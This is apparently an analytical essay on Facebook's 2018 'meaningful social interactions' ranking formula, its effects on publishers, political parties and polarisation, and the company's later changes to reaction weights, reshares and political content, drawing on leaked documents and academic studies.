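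Facebook lost users in some countries because of the new ranking. In April 2018, the company found that relying on MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. According to the 2019 note, Facebook could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and emphasizing recommended videos more. By the end of September 2018, it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with "appropriate amounts of video". Zuckerman suggested that results might vary by country because people use Facebook differently. In Myanmar, for example, people used it more as a news service than as a personal network.

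Facebook told the public that passive video was bad for people, but within nine months it was promoting more video in countries where a focus on conversation did not suit its business. The commercial benefit of MSI also faded, and in early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for it no longer helped increase sessions and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

### Complaints from publishers and parties

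Facebook had warned publishers that they would lose traffic, and many did. Hagey and Horwitz cite figures from the data firm Comscore comparing the first half of 2018 with the previous six months. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13%, ABC News's 12%, Breitbart's 46%, and that of Topix, a site known for local forums, 53%.

In the autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that publishers' most divisive content was going viral. His example was the BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. Articles about animals and self-care, and news videos, had trouble getting an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

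BuzzFeed had lost traffic, so it had an interest in getting the change reversed. But in complaining, Peretti also admitted that his own company did best with material he considered bad, which makes his complaint more credible.

Facebook's data scientists took the email seriously and wrote that the new approach was having "unhealthy side effects" on public posts about news and politics. A November 2018 memo, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", found that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when the posts had more negative comments. It then added 13 other popular publishers and domains to the analysis and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. The memo warned that some publishers would exploit this at their audience's expense.

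The memo found a correlation between negative comments and clicks, which could appear under any ranking because an infuriating article may attract both. The finding still shows that publishers who wanted clicks could gain from making people angry, and MSI gave them points for the comments as well.

In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported on a trip to the European Union, where several political parties had also told the company that the 2018 change had made politics worse. The parties said that engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had fallen sharply, so they felt they had to publish far more negative ones. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

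Harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

### Was the ranking responsible?

Under the formula, a post could clearly score well by starting an argument, but it is harder to establish how much this changed what people posted and saw.

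The complaints are weak evidence on their own, because the people making them had something at stake. A party that ran a negative campaign would probably rather blame Facebook's algorithm than itself. Some people also made the opposite complaint. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and other leading Republicans met Facebook executives in June 2018 to object to the changes. Parscale believed Facebook wanted to reduce the spread of conservative videos.

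Public data partly support the Polish parties' complaints about their incentives. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, analyzed the major parties' posts, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). He found that a mix of positive and negative posts did well before 2018, but that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared afterwards.

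The parties' own behaviour fits less well with the claim that MSI made them more negative. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, became more negative in 2015, after it lost elections and long before MSI. The governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Facebook's report did not name the party whose posts it estimated had become 80% negative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Batorski looked only at official pages, and he said much of the parties' online fighting took place elsewhere.

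The far-right Confederation party had no complaint about the ranking. Its head of social media called it a "hate algorithm" but added, "I think we are good with emotional messages."

In *Are Campaigns Getting Uglier, and Who Is to Blame?*, Klinger, Koc-Michalska and Russmann (2023) analysed 14,293 Facebook posts by parties in 12 countries. They found more negative campaigning, negative emotion and populist content in the 2019 European Parliament election than in the 2014 one. However, comparing two elections cannot show how much of the increase came after January 2018, and other events in those five years, such as the 2015 migrant crisis, may have contributed.

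The Journal's figure for Spain has a similar weakness. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that the percentage of insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months. But those months followed the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier whatever ranking formula Facebook used.

Data on news show similar trends. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) drew on a report by the tracking company NewsWhip that found articles on divisive topics had become more prominent. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found that engagement with news increased after the 2018 update, while its quality fell and liberals and conservatives read increasingly different news. These are also comparisons over time, so they cannot separate the effect of MSI from the effect of American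 politics in the same period.

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate what people's feeds would have contained without each of three ranking changes, in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The 2018 change had the most dramatic effect on the composition of feeds, and the balance between political and other posts shifted immediately and stayed different. This is hard to reconcile with the Facebook spokeswoman's comment to Metz that MSI was not a "sea change". The researchers suggest that controversial content probably survived the reduction in posts from Pages because it naturally produces the kind of interaction Facebook was rewarding.

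#### Local parties in the United States

Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, studied comments, shares and reactions on the pages of over a thousand local parties. They used a changepoint model, which estimates when a series of figures breaks from its previous pattern. It placed the break in the autumn of 2018. Kissell, in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, an interview with two of the researchers, gives the number of times people shared the parties' posts:

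| | January to June 2018 | January to June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Local Democratic parties | 222,297 | 800,659 |
| Local Republican parties | 150,862 | 1,684,586 |

Shares of Democratic posts increased 3.6-fold and shares of Republican posts 11-fold, although the Democratic parties posted more often in 2019. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, Republican parties saw no such jump on Twitter. This makes a general surge in Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation, though the two sites have different users.

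Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the finding "implausible". It argued that MSI had reduced public content, including posts by political parties, and that the trend coincided with a divisive election cycle. The first argument is not very persuasive, because a formula can reduce public posts overall and still favour those that people argue about.

The second is stronger. The break came several months after the launch of MSI and close to the midterm elections of November 2018. Republicans were still far ahead in the first half of 2019, but supporters who had become active on Facebook during the campaign may have stayed active. Cameron and colleagues also mention that Facebook changed the MSI metric in mid-2018, which could also explain the delay.

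Reuning and colleagues conclude only that it "seems possible" that the ranking led to the difference. Reuning said they could not identify its effect directly because Facebook is not open about its algorithm. The study also measures which party gained, and a gain for Republicans is not in itself evidence that posts became angrier.

#### Facebook's defence

Facebook's general reply is that the divisions are much older than the change. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesperson said in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. In an October 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Facebook argued that polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media existed, and that it has fallen in a number of countries where people use social media heavily. Facebook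 also said that polarising content circulates on messaging apps that have no ranking.

These are good reasons to doubt that MSI divided whole societies. But the publishers, the parties and Facebook's own data scientists had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and encouraged people to make more of them. This could be true even in a country where polarisation was falling for other reasons.

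The memo partly concedes the point, acknowledging that people became more likely to see posts by a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views. It adds that Facebook has tools to limit harmful content and that the prevalence of hate speech is down to about 0.05%. But a party's attack on its opponents, or an argument about a BuzzFeed list, would not normally count as hate speech.

Zuckerberg said that it was "deeply illogical" to think Facebook deliberately promoted anger for profit, because advertisers do not want to appear next to it. He may be right about the intention, but the formula could reward anger even if nobody at Facebook wanted it to. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, said Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together, but the platform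 had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire.

MSI probably replaced one harm with another. It shifted the feed away from passively watched media, at least until Facebook brought back video in some countries, but it gave publishers and political parties a new reason to provoke people. Nobody has measured how much the change increased anger on Facebook. The best evidence that particular parts of the formula did damage is what happened when Facebook later weakened them.

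## Facebook's repairs to the 2018 formula

From 2018 to early 2021, Facebook kept meaningful social interactions as its goal but changed the formula one part at a time. It cut the weight of emoji reactions, stopped counting some comments, limited a bonus for live video and dropped the downstream prediction for certain posts. Press accounts of the leaked documents often include Facebook's conclusion about a repair but not the experiment behind it.

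### The angry reaction

Facebook counted each emoji reaction (angry, sad, love, "haha" or "wow") as five likes, reasoning that people who picked an emoji felt more than people who pressed "like". A staff member asked whether this would give the News Feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" (Nieman Lab, 2021). The same person warned that it might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

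In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a newsletter article about the leaked documents, adds anti-vaccine content. This correlation doesn't show how much the extra weight on angry reactions had spread such posts. But it was reason enough to change the weight, because a platform works against itself when it awards points for an action that tends to accompany posts it wants to show less often.

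Some writers thought the press made too much of this. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that The Washington Post's article on the reaction weights left readers thinking Facebook had chosen to reward anger, when the company had favoured all five new emojis. Wolfe (2021), in the magazine Reason, compared 11 billion love reactions a week with 429 million angry ones. Both points concern Facebook's intentions more than the effect. A feed ranks posts against one another, so angry reactions could be rare across the whole site and still supply most of the points for the posts that provoked them.

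Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in three steps. According to the Washington Post, Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four in 2018, and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020, it set the angry reaction to zero. Love and sad reactions became worth two likes, according to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*. The table applies these weights to two invented posts, each with 100 likes and 200 emoji reactions.

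| | Angry weight | Love weight | Score with 200 angry reactions | Score with 200 love reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 900 | 900 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 400 | 400 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

Facebook cut the weight of an emoji reaction to four times that of a like, and later to one and a half times, which made emotional posts less dominant over posts that people simply liked. But until September 2020, a post that angered people still scored as much as one that touched them if both got the same number of reactions. According to The Washington Post, staff proposed in 2019 that Facebook distinguish between the emojis, and managers rejected the idea. Metz quotes a note from that December in which an employee called the proposals "promising".

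Public relations also influenced the final weight. In July 2020, the people drafting the new weights discussed with Facebook's communications staff whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

After the cut to zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on the site as before. This is the clearest success among Facebook's repairs, and it suggests that the company could have acted on its 2019 finding with little or no loss of user activity.

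Nieman Lab gives no figures for the size of the improvement or how long it lasted. Facebook also planned to change several other parts of the formula at about the same time, so the change to the angry reaction may not account for all of the improvement.

Setting the weight of angry reactions to zero also leaves the other rewards for an angry post in place. In the earlier example of a post blaming cyclists for traffic jams, 10 angry reactions supplied 50 of the 970 points, and 30 comments supplied 900. Without the angry reactions, the post would still score 920, nearly three times as much as the friend's news about her nursing exams. The improvement Facebook measured suggests that many harmful posts relied more on reactions than this one does, but the change did nothing about posts that spread because people argued in the comments.

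### Comments of a single character

The September 2020 revision also closed an easy way to game the formula. A comment too short to count as "significant" still earned 15 points, and The Washington Post reports that even a single full stop qualified for them. Twenty friends who each typed one could add 300 points to a post, roughly the total score of an average post. Facebook stopped counting single-character comments and deleted comments.

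This repair was very narrow, since a rule against single characters would not exclude "Ok". Cameron and colleagues list other internal notes in which staff considered similar cases, including one on whether stickers in comments should count for less. Another describes a plan to stop counting clickbait, bullying and excessive commenting towards the MSI metric. This was potentially more important than the single-character rule, because Facebook used the metric to judge whether its other changes had worked. As long as bullying added to the metric, any change that reduced bullying would look a little worse than it was.

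### Why demotions failed on the worst posts

Facebook demoted some posts, such as those its systems judged hateful or false, by cutting their scores by 50% to 90%. This worked on most posts. But *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that scores had no upper limit, and that some reached a billion or more when the average was a few hundred. Even after a 90% cut, a post with a billion points would still have 100 million.

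Suppose a user's feed contains many harmless posts with 300 points each. The table shows what would happen to three harmful posts under different penalties. The cap of 500 is invented.

| Original score | Cut by 50% | Cut by 90% | Capped at 500, then cut by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 30 | 150 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 250 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 250 |

Halving a post's score pushes the 300-point post below the harmless ones, and a 90% cut does the same for the 2,000-point post. But the billion-point post stays at the top of the feed after either cut. Facebook would have to halve that post's score 22 times to get it below 300.

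The formula gave very high scores to posts that were predicted to provoke a lot of interaction, so demotions were least effective on the harmful posts likely to spread furthest. An employee who noticed the problem wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working". The problem would be easy to miss in a test that counted how many demoted posts had fallen in the ranking, because nearly all of them would have. The few exceptions could still account for a large share of what people saw.

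Halving a score preserves half of its lead, however large that lead is. A cap removes everything above a fixed limit, so an ordinary demotion is then enough. The cap has to come first, because if Facebook halved the billion-point post before capping it, the post would end up with 500 points, the same as if it had never been demoted.

Caps also have a drawback, because they treat every post above the limit as equally valuable. The formula might therefore no longer be able to rank a close friend's wedding above a moderately popular joke. Unlike a demotion, however, a cap doesn't depend on anyone recognising that a particular post is harmful.

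Some of Facebook's demotions were hitting the wrong posts, so the alternative of making demotions much harsher would have done more damage each time this happened. According to a 2021 note described by Cameron and colleagues, certain demotions were less accurate than they should have been, partly because the system relied on web addresses. According to another note, restrictions and demotions were falling disproportionately on content discussing Palestine.

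#### The live-video multiplier

The term for live video could outweigh the rest of the formula. Facebook weighted posts with live video up to 600 times as heavily as posts with recorded video, photos or text. It reduced the maximum to 60 times after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

A post that would score 300 points without the bonus would score 180,000 as a live video under the old maximum, or 90,000 after a 50% demotion. Under the new maximum, the live video would score 18,000. Even a 90% demotion would leave it with 1,800 points, six times its score without the bonus.

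The new limit cut the largest bonus to a tenth of its previous size, but it capped the multiplier, not the score. A harmful broadcast that got the full bonus could still outrank ordinary posts even after receiving the strongest demotion. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports no test of whether people saw fewer harmful broadcasts after the change.

### Downstream MSI

Facebook's data scientists had also begun to doubt the formula's treatment of reshares. In April 2019, one of them proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Hagey and Horwitz quote him as explaining that harmful content can go viral "often before we can catch it and mitigate its effects". Limiting deep reshares would slow this content without anyone having to identify it first.

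Data scientists later focused on downstream MSI, the part of the formula that predicted engagement further along the chain of reshares. In an invented example, two posts compete for the top of a user's feed. A neighbour's photo earns 12 points for what the user is likely to do with it and 1 point for what people further along the chain are likely to do. A rumour about stolen ballot boxes earns 6 points for the user and 15 for the people further along. Without the downstream prediction, the photo would win by 12 points to 6, but including it puts the rumour ahead by 21 to 13. The user therefore sees the rumour first, despite not being very interested in it, because other people probably will be interested.

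In early tests, reducing this part of the formula for civic and health information helped limit false content. Facebook made this change in the spring of 2020. However, the change depended on software to recognise civic and health posts, and the software missed many of them in the countries where Facebook was most worried about violence.

#### The "Big Levers" experiment

This gap was one reason for an experiment that staff announced in an internal post, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*. They wanted to know which general limits on virality would best reduce inflammatory posts and misinformation during a crisis. They chose three:

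- A "reshare speed limit" slowed down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares.
- A "reshare depth demotion" reduced the distribution of posts at least two reshares away from the original.
- The last option removed downstream MSI for all posts, whatever their subject.

Facebook planned to run the experiment for a month in most of the countries it considered at highest risk, excluding the United States. The experiment would cover 4% of users, with 3% split among the three changes and 1% in a control group. Staff planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation and "essential content", along with growth metrics such as MSI and sessions.

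None of these changes required Facebook to judge individual posts. Staff thought this made the changes easier to defend. In crises such as those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, staff had also found that such methods had the highest recall, meaning they caught the largest share of the posts that might lead to violence. Measures with high recall usually affect many harmless posts too. An appeal for blood donors can spread through a chain of reshares just as a rumour can, which is presumably why staff wanted to measure essential content.

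In the comments, a colleague pointed out that the data linking reshare depth to misinformation came only from the United States. The reply was that Facebook had already demoted deeply reshared posts in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had seen this reduce inflammatory content.

Later research gives some support to limiting the depth of reshares. González-Bailón and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, analysed about a billion posts that American adults reshared around the 2020 election. Misinformation spread more slowly than other content and relied on a small number of active users to pass it along in long chains. If the same is true elsewhere, demoting posts for reshare depth would catch more misinformation than limiting the speed of spread, which could miss slow-moving posts. But the staff were mainly concerned about inflammatory posts, which may spread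 differently.

The announcement describes a planned test, so it contains no results. Like other small, short tests, this one could show how each limit affected the spread of existing posts, but not whether people would stop writing inflammatory ones.

#### The condition for a wider launch

In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, described a meeting where she had presented several repairs to Mark Zuckerberg. Her team wanted to extend the downstream change beyond civic and health posts, and beyond the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making changes. Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but Stepanov wrote that he didn't think Facebook could "go broad", and that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

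Zuckerberg's condition made MSI a guardrail metric for a repair to MSI ranking. Facebook had added the downstream prediction to find posts that would generate comments and shares, so removing it was likely to reduce both. MSI would have fallen even if most of the lost comments had been insults under false stories. The condition therefore favoured repairs that left total interaction unchanged, as the cut to the angry reaction apparently did, over repairs that removed harmful interactions.

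Some caution was reasonable, because reshares also carry useful information and a fall in interaction might mean that people valued the site less. But a successful repair could also reduce interaction, so Facebook couldn't use MSI to tell the two apart. It would have needed to ask users about the quality of their feeds, or count the harmful posts they saw, and decide how much interaction it was willing to give up for an improvement. In the summer of 2021, Facebook began to expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

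### Removing reshares or ranking by time

Critics of the formula often propose something simpler, such as showing posts in chronological order. Facebook and outside academics tested a chronological feed and a feed without reshares during the 2020 US election, and published both experiments in Science in 2023.

The academics worked with researchers at Meta. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had influenced the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Meta could not censor the findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the text, according to UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

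Participants were American adults who responded to an invitation at the top of their feed. They agreed to share data about their activity and to answer up to five surveys. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an altered feed or the usual one for three months. In the reshare experiment, this period ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020.

Iyer reports that 193,880 people joined through Facebook, or 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* reports 7,730 participants in the reshare experiment. The larger number probably covers several studies, since a related experiment on like-minded sources had 23,377 participants. The participants were unusually heavy users. Those with the normal feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American who used it at least monthly. The researchers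 weighted their main estimates to make them more representative.

#### What people saw

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that people with a chronological feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. Iyer adds that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of their viewing moved to other platforms' recommenders.

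On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil content by almost half. But it increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, and people also saw more political content. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from opposing sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, because people saw more from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences.

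*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that people whose feeds had no reshares saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group, according to Iyer's figures, and didn't noticeably move to other platforms.

However, participants whose feeds had no reshares knew less about the news. This result is clear within the sample, but less certain for all users. Reshares evidently carried accurate news as well as false news, and removing both left people less informed.

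The share of the feed's content from friends also fell by 10 percentage points, while the share from groups rose by 8 and the share from Pages by 2. Facebook had changed its ranking in 2018 partly to show people more from their friends, and many reshares came from friends. A blanket ban on reshares would therefore have fixed one fault in the 2018 formula but undermined one of its main purposes.

#### What people believed

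Neither change significantly affected political polarisation, measured both as how far apart people were on issues and as affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The chronological feed had no significant effect on political knowledge either. In a related experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third also did not change attitudes.

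These results count against the idea that a few months of ranking by engagement makes people much more polarised, but they don't rule out small effects that build up over years. Solomon Messing, a former Facebook researcher, argues in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the data are too noisy to detect such effects. He is sceptical that the feed traps people in political bubbles, and notes that ranking reduced political content from like-minded sources compared with a chronological feed. But he also says it is wrong to claim that the studies exonerate Meta.

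Talia Stroud and Tucker, who led the academic team, suggest that three months may have been too short, or that people get their political information from too many other places. Participants' friends also still had the usual feed, and publishers had the same incentives, so the experiments could not show what would happen to political posts if everyone switched.

A more targeted change to the feed did alter how people on X felt about the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a 10-day experiment with 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and changed how prominently these posts appeared. The result can't be transferred directly to Facebook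 in 2020, but it suggests that the amount of hostility in a feed may matter more than whether posts appear in chronological order. Unlike chronological ranking, this method requires someone to define what counts as hostile.

#### The dispute over emergency measures

Facebook changed its normal ranking while the experiments were running. Staff had a list of temporary "break the glass" measures for the election (NPR, 2021). The measures included reducing the visibility of posts that seemed likely to incite violence and slowing the growth of political groups. After the vote, Facebook temporarily boosted news from authoritative sources.

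In Science in 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that the emergency measures had reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual. Readers might mistakenly conclude from it that Facebook's algorithm normally shows less misinformation than a chronological feed would.

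The criticism matters for the finding about untrustworthy sources. Because the study assigned people at random, the difference between the two groups was real, but it might have been smaller or even reversed under Facebook's everyday ranking. The criticism doesn't cast the same doubt on the finding that people spent less time on a chronological feed. It does narrow the conclusion about polarisation, which is that replacing the algorithm made no detectable difference at a time when Facebook was working unusually hard to make it less inflammatory.

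Facebook had also permanently removed downstream MSI from civic and health posts months before the experiments began, and it planned to stop counting angry reactions around October 1, a week after the reshare experiment started. So the control group was using a repaired formula, and the studies didn't test whether the original 2018 version made people more polarised.

Facebook reversed its emergency boost for authoritative news, according to a December 2020 New York Times report linked in *Facebook Election Backsliding*, a briefing by the campaign group Accountable Tech. The briefing also quotes Samidh Chakrabarti, the former head of Facebook's civic integrity team, who complained in 2022 that Meta's plans for that year's midterm elections didn't mention temporary ranking changes. He thought these changes mattered much more than any specific content moderation policy.

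## Facebook's removal of engagement signals from political posts

Many critics of the 2018 formula wanted Facebook to stop rewarding posts for the comments and shares they were likely to attract. In 2021, Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. It then tested a much blunter measure, demoting those subjects as far as possible, and dropped it in mid-2022. In January 2025, Meta completely stopped holding back political content.

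Most of the internal evidence comes from *Facebook Wanted Out of Politics*, a January 2023 Wall Street Journal report that drew on company documents. Election Law Blog reprints the report's opening paragraphs, and a Techdirt article on the difficulty of content moderation quotes several of its main findings.

### Ranking without comments and shares

Three weeks after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Zuckerberg told investors that people "don't want politics and fighting to take over their experience", in a remark quoted by Social Media Today. Two weeks later, Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, announced that Facebook would temporarily show less political content to a small percentage of people in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and soon afterwards in the United States. The tests exempted government pages and COVID-19 information from health agencies. (Stepanov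 was the manager who had presented her team's repairs to Zuckerberg in 2020.)

At the end of August, Facebook added that some tests would put "less emphasis" on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely people were to give negative feedback about it. This understated the change, which removed all the points a post got for predicted comments and shares ("We take away all weight", in the words of a later internal document). In 2020, Facebook had removed only the prediction of what would happen further along a chain of reshares, but now it also ignored how likely the user was to comment or share.

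Staff considered the change "defensible" because it did not involve censoring viewpoints or using imprecise software to pick out bad posts. (As in 2020, Facebook still needed software to recognise which posts were political.)

The test results were good. Views of civic content, Facebook's term for posts about politics and social issues, fell by nearly a third, according to a Taiwan FactCheck Center article by 何蕙安 that summarizes the Journal's report in Chinese. Comments on these posts fell by two-thirds and angry reactions to them by nearly half. Across the site, angry reactions fell by a quarter, and bullying, misinformation and graphic violence also declined. People also said their feeds were more worth their time.

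Comments fell partly because views fell. But if views drop to two-thirds of their old level and comments to one-third, people comment half as often on the posts they see. This suggests that the new ranking also showed them less argumentative posts.

Facebook's log-ins fell by 0.18%, and the company apparently thought the change was worth the loss. In 2020, Zuckerberg had been unwilling to launch a weaker fix if it materially reduced interaction.

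In May 2022, Facebook said that people in the tests reported seeing less content they did not find valuable. It applied the change worldwide that July. In April 2023, it said it was giving more weight to surveys about which posts people found informative, meaningful or worth their time. It also said it was taking steps to avoid showing several political posts in a row.

### The attempt to mute politics

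In late 2021, while those tests were still running, Zuckerberg and Meta's board considered a range of options and chose the most drastic, demoting posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. People familiar with the discussions told the Journal that Zuckerberg and the board were tired of endless accusations of bias and censorship. Facebook tested the change in the United States and Canada and planned to launch it more widely in the summer of 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs*.

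Removing a weight from the ranking formula and demoting a topic have different effects. Suppose a broadcaster's report on a vaccine study scores 100 points, 40 of them for predicted comments and shares, while a post calling doctors liars scores 200, with 180 from the same predictions. If Facebook removes the points for comments and shares, the report ranks higher, by 60 to 20. If it instead cuts both totals by 80%, the angry post still ranks higher, by 40 to 20, and both fall below a recipe with 90 points. The demotion reduces the amount of health content people see without improving which health posts rank highest.

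In Facebook's tests, the mix of sources got worse. Views of publishers that Facebook considered high-quality, such as Fox News and CNN, fell more than views of outlets that users considered less trustworthy. The Washington Examiner reports that CNN and Fox News lost 40% to 60% of their views and that less trustworthy outlets gained, but the Journal says only that those outlets lost less. Techdirt's explanation is that established outlets are often the ones covering sensitive topics.

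User complaints about misinformation rose, as one would expect if reliable sources lost the most. Donations through Facebook's fundraising tool also fell in the first half of 2022, though people may have had other reasons to give less.

The changes did not improve Facebook's reputation either. Around 60% of American users still thought Facebook had a negative effect on politics. This is a weak test of the ranking, since people's opinions of Facebook also depend on news coverage and years of using the site. Someone whose feed became calmer for a few months might not notice, or might not credit Facebook for it.

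An internal presentation warned that by suppressing civic content broadly, Facebook was "likely also targeting content users do want to see". Most users wanted at least as much civic content as they already had, but disliked the divisiveness and misinformation in it. Zuckerberg had told investors that people were tired of "politics and fighting". Most of the complaints were about the fighting, but the demotion targeted political content in general.

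According to 何蕙安, Iyer, a former data science manager at Meta, told the Journal that the company should work on the mechanisms that make posts go viral, and warned that having employees decide which speech is good or bad would create more problems.

The Washington Times (2023) reports that Facebook's own analysis concluded that heavy demotions came at a "high and inefficient cost". Zuckerberg ended the plan by the end of June 2022. Meta's spokeswoman said the company had tried various approaches and settled on changes that reduced politics while giving people the experiences they wanted.

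The demotion therefore reduced the amount of politics in the feed but created a new harm, because a larger share of the remaining news came from sources people distrusted. Removing the weights on comments and shares looks much more successful, at least in tests.

### What happened to news on Facebook

Social Media Today quotes an internal estimate that politics fell from 6% of views in the feed around the 2020 election to less than 3%. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because people post and read more about politics during a presidential campaign.

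Publishers continued to lose readers after Facebook dropped the harsher plan. Courier Newsroom published 14.5% more articles in October 2022, but its reach on Facebook fell by 42.5%. The magazine Mother Jones reached 35% fewer people in 2022 than in 2021. The Journal also found that some publishers had turned to sensational crime stories after noticing that political and health stories no longer did well. It gave no figure for how many did this, but a small test would miss this kind of adaptation.

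The best outside evidence comes from *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers 5.2 million posts that 40 American news outlets published between January 2016 and February 2025, which drew 7.9 billion reactions. It compares them with about 396,000 posts from 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the NFL.

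View counts were available for only some of the posts, so the researchers used reactions as a proxy for visibility. Among posts with view counts, the correlation with views was 0.79 for reactions but only 0.42 for comments.

The researchers used changepoint detection, as in the earlier study of local parties, rather than starting from the dates Facebook had announced. The company had made about 400 relevant announcements over the period, and changes may have taken effect earlier or later than it said. The researchers found 11 breaks in reactions to news, then looked for events around the same time that might explain each one. Seven of the breaks came after Facebook's first announcement in February 2021.

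By their estimate, a typical news post got 2,397 reactions between April 2020 and March 2021, but only 520 between June 2023 and April 2024. This is a fall of 78%. Two of the drops along the way were statistically significant:

- In spring 2022, the average fell from 1,793 to 1,185, around the time Facebook was extending the new ranking to more users.
- In summer 2023, it fell from 845 to 520, soon after Facebook's further changes that April and close to the date when Meta blocked news in Canada.

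The 78% fall is measured from an unusually busy year, with a presidential election and the start of the pandemic. Measured from the average for the two years before that, 1,551, the fall is about two-thirds. This is still much larger than the drop from 1,963 to 1,551 around the 2018 change.

#### Comparing news with other pages

Talaga and colleagues then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. In spring 2022, reactions to news fell to 66% of their previous level. If reactions to the other pages had risen by 10% at the same time (an invented figure), the researchers would have divided 0.66 by 1.10 and estimated that Facebook's changes had cut reactions to news by 40%.

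This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The researchers found no significant difference between their trends before February 2021. Afterwards, reactions to the non-news pages rose by 78% while reactions to news fell by 78%. Both significant drops in news also appeared in this comparison.

The comparison between the two groups may exaggerate the loss to news. A feed has limited room, so if Facebook shows less news, it has to show more of something else, and pages such as Netflix's may benefit. But the fall in reactions to news is very large even without the comparison. The researchers also found that outlets kept posting at a fairly steady rate, the number of American Facebook users was stable, and visits to the news sites they could check did not fall in parallel.

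Facebook's changes therefore very likely caused most of the decline, but the study can't separate their individual effects. For example, the drop in spring 2022 came while Facebook was still testing the harsher demotion in the United States. Reactions then fell another 56% from their 2022 level after Facebook had abandoned that plan, so the supposedly milder approach was still harsh for publishers.

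### Which outlets lost the most

Talaga and colleagues conclude that low-quality outlets lost the most, but Facebook's internal documents reported larger losses for high-quality publishers. In the study's raw averages, which group lost more depends partly on the years chosen.

| Outlets | Reactions per post, 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | Change, 2021–22 | Change, 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 4,257 | 1,862 | 1,027 | −56% | −76% |
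| Medium quality | 1,214 | 1,062 | 702 | −13% | −42% |
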